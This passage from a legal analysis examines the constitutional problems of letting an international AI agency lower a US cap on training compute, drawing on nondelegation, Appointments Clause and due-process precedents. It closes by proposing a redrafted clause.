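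The FCC case also concerned a body outside the government. A private nonprofit estimates what the fund will need, and the challengers argued that the FCC had handed it the power to set the charge. The Court replied that outsiders may make recommendations as long as these take effect only with the agency's approval, even if the agency gives it readily. It relied on two coal cases. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a new law under which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a federal agency approved, rejected or changed them.

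An agency that only advises would fit the 1940 case. Clause 6 looks more like the law from 1936, especially when read with clause 2. The treaty's parties own the only developer allowed to exceed the cap, and they would presumably also run the agency that sets the cap for everyone else.

Government lawyers would probably quote Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority but wrote separately that the nondelegation doctrine plays an "even more limited role" in foreign policy and national security. He reasoned that the president has his own constitutional responsibilities in those fields, but clause 6 gives the president no role. Kavanaugh also worried about delegations to agencies the president doesn't control, because voters can't hold anyone responsible for their bad decisions.

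### A pesticide and the ozone treaty

The ruling closest to clause 6 is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and Congress wrote the treaty's terms into the Clean Air Act in 1990. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming one of these chemicals, the pesticide methyl bromide, by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved at their meetings.

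The United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons for 2005. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and agreed the next March on 8,942 tons. Of this, 7,659 tons could come from new production and imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also said countries should allow new production only where stocks were not enough.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule that allowed the full 7,659 tons, although the national stockpile seemed to be at least as large as the year's allowance. The rule also let farmers without a critical use draw on the stockpile. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the parties' decisions were law and that the EPA had broken them.

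The court first dismissed the case because it thought the risk to the group's members was trivial, but it changed its mind on rehearing. Estimates of a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule ranged from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000, so two to four of the group's nearly half a million members could expect to get it.

The group still lost. Judge Raymond Randolph reasoned that if the parties' decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or let the parties amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. To avoid the serious constitutional questions that both possibilities raised, he read the treaty as an "agreement to agree", which other governments could enforce only through negotiation. He compared it to a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles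 per hour, he wrote, nobody would say they had changed American law. The parties also met again after the EPA issued its rule and did not object to it, which supported his reading.

Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but stressed how narrow it was. The decisions did not interpret an unclear phrase in the treaty, and no international tribunal had issued them. The court therefore did not decide what force an interpretation or a tribunal's judgment would have.

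The case shows that judges will avoid concluding that Congress has given an international body lawmaking power if the wording allows another reading. It does not establish that Congress cannot give such a body that power. Clause 6 does not allow another reading, because it makes the new figure binding on everyone in the United States.

The ozone treaty also has a provision closer to clause 6. Its parties can make "adjustments" to the phaseout schedule without a new ratification, and the Clean Air Act defines the treaty to include them. Both sides in the lawsuit agreed that the decisions on critical uses were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on that definition. Congress was more careful with methyl bromide. After the parties set the 2005 deadline by an adjustment in 1997, Congress passed a law requiring the EPA to follow the schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998. Such a law delegates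 nothing to the parties, because Congress knows the schedule before it votes.

### Silence as consent

Under a 1946 whaling convention, a new rule from the International Whaling Commission binds each member country that does not object in time. An American statute lets the secretary of state object and punishes people who break the commission's rules. In 1977 the commission ended an exemption that had let Alaska Natives hunt bowhead whales. The hunters persuaded a judge to order the secretary of state to object, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the order in *Adams v. Vance* (1978) because it interfered too much with diplomacy. An AI company that sued to force an objection to a new international cap would probably lose too. The case did not decide whether Congress may make it a crime to break rules that an international body writes.

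*Consumers' Research* gives limited support to an opt-out treaty, under which an international body's cap would bind Americans unless the secretary objected by a deadline. Under the FCC's rules, each new charge is "deemed approved" fourteen days after the commission publishes it. The challengers said this let a nonprofit's figures become law without any action by the commission. The Court answered that the commission had already reviewed the figures and set the charge, so the fourteen days were only a last chance to reconsider. Under an opt-out treaty, a cap could become law even if no American official had looked at it. A defender could reply that a secretary who lets the deadline pass has made a choice, for which the president is answerable. That might persuade a court, but requiring the secretary's signature would avoid the argument. The main reason to prefer an opt-out is that it makes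 refusal politically harder.

The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It* would go further and treat silence as consent to amending the treaty itself. An amendment recommended by the agency's council would count as approved unless a party rejected it within 90 days. The president could therefore accept a new obligation without asking the Senate, by letting the deadline pass.

### Whether foreign inspectors are federal officers

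The Appointments Clause became an issue in the 1990s because of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors. John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the fullest version of the objection in Senate testimony. The testimony appears in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997). He argued from the premise that everyone who uses federal power must ultimately answer to the American people. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court said that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer of the United States. The president must appoint such officers with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser ones.

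Yoo thought the treaty's inspectors plainly met this test. Their organization would choose which American buildings to search, and its teams would decide what to examine and whom to interview. Without federal law authorizing them, they would have no more right to enter a factory than any private citizen. Yoo pointed out that even tax inspectors and army chaplains had counted as officers. If the inspectors abused their power, voters would have no remedy unless the country left the treaty.

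Yoo thought Congress could fix the problem, so his argument is less absolute than the title of the published testimony. American officials could conduct the searches, handle the samples and question employees while the international team watched and advised. Alternatively, the president or the Secretary of Commerce could appoint the inspectors as American officers. The inspectors would not have to be citizens, but they would need Congress's permission to hold office under a foreign government at the same time.

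These remedies would not address who chooses the buildings to be searched. For that, Yoo proposed that a judge issue a warrant or, if the Constitution allowed searches without one, that the Secretary of Commerce review each request. The judge or Secretary would need real power to refuse, because if they approved every request automatically, the foreign organization would still be choosing the buildings.

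Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed with Yoo and added an argument from the Tenth Amendment. The federal government has only the powers that the people gave it, and in Pilon's view they never gave Congress the power to delegate its powers to foreign officials. He also doubted Yoo's remedies, because if the United States could refuse an inspection, so could every other country, and the inspections would become useless. He concluded that the Senate had to choose between an unconstitutional treaty and an ineffective one.

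The warrant rules that Congress adopted in 1998 are close to Yoo's proposal, and Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, treats them as having solved the constitutional problem. It's harder to tell whether Pilon was right about effectiveness, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

One reply to Yoo is that international officials use authority that comes from a treaty and don't hold federal office. The Jay Treaty of 1794 set up commissions that decided claims against both governments, and nobody treated their British members as American officers. The Justice Department advised in 1996 that the Appointments Clause does not apply to authority given to people outside the federal government. This reply works well for bodies that settle disputes between governments, but it is less convincing for clause 6, because American prosecutors would charge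 people under an act of Congress whose most important number came from the agency.

Another reply is that Congress stays in control because it can always pass a new law. Law & Liberty's *Facilitating not Hindering American Compliance with International Law* makes this point about international judgments and treaties that courts apply directly. A later statute can override these, but the power to repeal a law does not make it constitutional. The Court struck down two laws in 1935 even though Congress could have repealed them. Repealing clause 6 would also require either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

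Yoo's argument became stronger on June 29, 2026, when six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, in a passage quoted by Ballotpedia, that the people who use that power can "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can remove them. The case concerned American officials and involved no treaty. Still, the president cannot fire the head of an international agency, so justices who accept this reasoning would probably reject clause 6.

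### Orders and appeals

Under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, the agency could refuse a training run if it did not get enough access to the data, extend its 30-day review without limit, and order a pause if a model's behavior looked worrying. Appeals against delay would go to the agency's director or council. The draft mostly places duties on governments, so the United States could carry out each order through its own officials. But orders sent directly to OpenAI would run into all four constitutional limits.

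Due process would be a particular problem. The government can lower the cap for everyone without a hearing if it gives notice, but when it acts against one company, that company can usually demand a hearing before a neutral decision-maker. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed that a board of independent optometrists in Alabama could not judge optometrists who worked for a competing business. If clause 2 were in force, OpenAI could make the same complaint about a council of governments that owned its only legal competitor.

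International panels already hear some appeals of American agencies' decisions. The panels began under trade agreements with Canada and Mexico, including the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 kept them. When the United States puts extra duties on Canadian goods because they are subsidized or unfairly low-priced, an importer or producer can take the case to a panel of five people from the two countries instead of an American court. The panel applies American law, and its decision binds the American agency. Federal courts can review the decision only on constitutional grounds.

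The D.C. Circuit has dismissed two challenges to the panels without deciding whether they are constitutional. It dismissed the first, by a trade coalition, in 1997 because the coalition had not shown that the panels had harmed it. American lumber producers brought a stronger case in 2005, after losing before panels on Canadian lumber, but the court dismissed it after the United States and Canada settled their dispute in 2006. If a court holds that the panels' decisions cannot bind an American agency, the statute lets the president accept them on the country's behalf.

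Even if the panels are valid, they would be weak precedent for an AI agency. Congress has long let executive officials decide disputes over import duties, which involve the government's own revenue, but only a court can convict someone of a crime. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an American agency could not fine a man for securities fraud without giving him a jury trial. An international panel that fined OpenAI would be even harder to defend.

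### Bradley, Ku and Swaine

Scholars disagree about how serious these problems are. Julian Ku, in Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013), criticizes Henkin for being too dismissive of them and praises Curtis Bradley for applying the same constitutional limits to international bodies as to American ones. Edward Swaine, whose 2004 article the D.C. Circuit cited in the ozone case, is more favorable to delegating authority to international bodies, partly because it spreads power among more institutions.

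Ku and Bradley agree that courts can avoid most of the difficulty by treating an international body's decisions as promises that Congress must carry out, as *Medellín* did with World Court judgments. They also agree that this does not work in every case, such as treaty amendments and the NAFTA panels. It would not help clause 6 either, because in that clause Congress has already told courts to apply the agency's figure.

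Bradley and Ku disagree about the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined. Bradley compares sending an American there to extraditing someone to a foreign country. Ku replies that the court would try the person for crimes the United States could have prosecuted itself, and so would exercise part of the American power to punish. The United States once objected on similar grounds when Britain proposed international courts to suppress the slave trade. It joined such courts in 1862, but they could condemn only ships and could not convict their crews. The disagreement could matter for AI because a note to the treaty draft suggests making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

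### A safer clause 6

Justice Gorsuch has proposed the strictest test with real support on the Court. He dissented in *Consumers' Research*, joined by Thomas and Alito, and had set out his broader view in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Under that view, Congress must make the policy choices itself, though it may let a rule depend on a fact that the executive branch finds. A clause written to meet this test, and Yoo's, could say:

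> The international agency may recommend a lower cap, but its decisions have no legal force in the United States. Within 30 days of a recommendation, the Secretary of Commerce shall decide whether new training methods let a run of 5 × 10^24 operations match what a run of 10^25 could produce when this act became law. If they do, the cap in clause 1 falls to 5 × 10^24. The Secretary shall apply the same test to 2 × 10^24 and 10^24 operations. Only Congress may set a cap below 10^24. The Secretary shall reject any recommendation that the evidence does not support. A new cap applies only to training that takes place more than 30 days after the Secretary publishes it, and it does not change which models clause 3 covers. Anyone affected may ask a federal court to review the Secretary's decision.

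In this version, Congress chooses every figure, and the Secretary, whom the president can fire, decides only whether the facts justify moving to the next one. A court could still rule that comparing models takes too much judgment to count as finding a fact, in which case Congress would have to vote on each step.

Under the original wording, each cut would also have forced companies to give up models that had been legal the day before. The sentence about clause 3 prevents this.

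Under the redraft, a new cap could take 60 days to apply instead of 30. If the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year, they would fall by about 17 percent in 60 days and 9 percent in 30, a small difference. A court that suspended the new cap for a year would do much more damage than the extra 30 days. A sudden discovery would also be dangerous, because the Secretary would have to give notice before anyone could go to prison, while the director-general in the treaty draft could lower the limit at once. If the operations needed kept falling at the same rate, the list of figures would run out after about two years, and the treaty would then depend on Congress.

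The loss of credibility is more serious. China could not be sure that the Secretary would accept a recommendation, and a president who disliked the treaty could fire a Secretary who accepted one. The treaty could partly make up for this by letting every party keep its old cap if one of them refused the new one. Pilon's worry about weakened inspections applies less here, because the United States could not hide a refusal to change a published limit the way a country can hide chemical weapons. The original clause 6 would also have been less reliable than it looked, since an American court might have struck it down after China had lowered its own cap.
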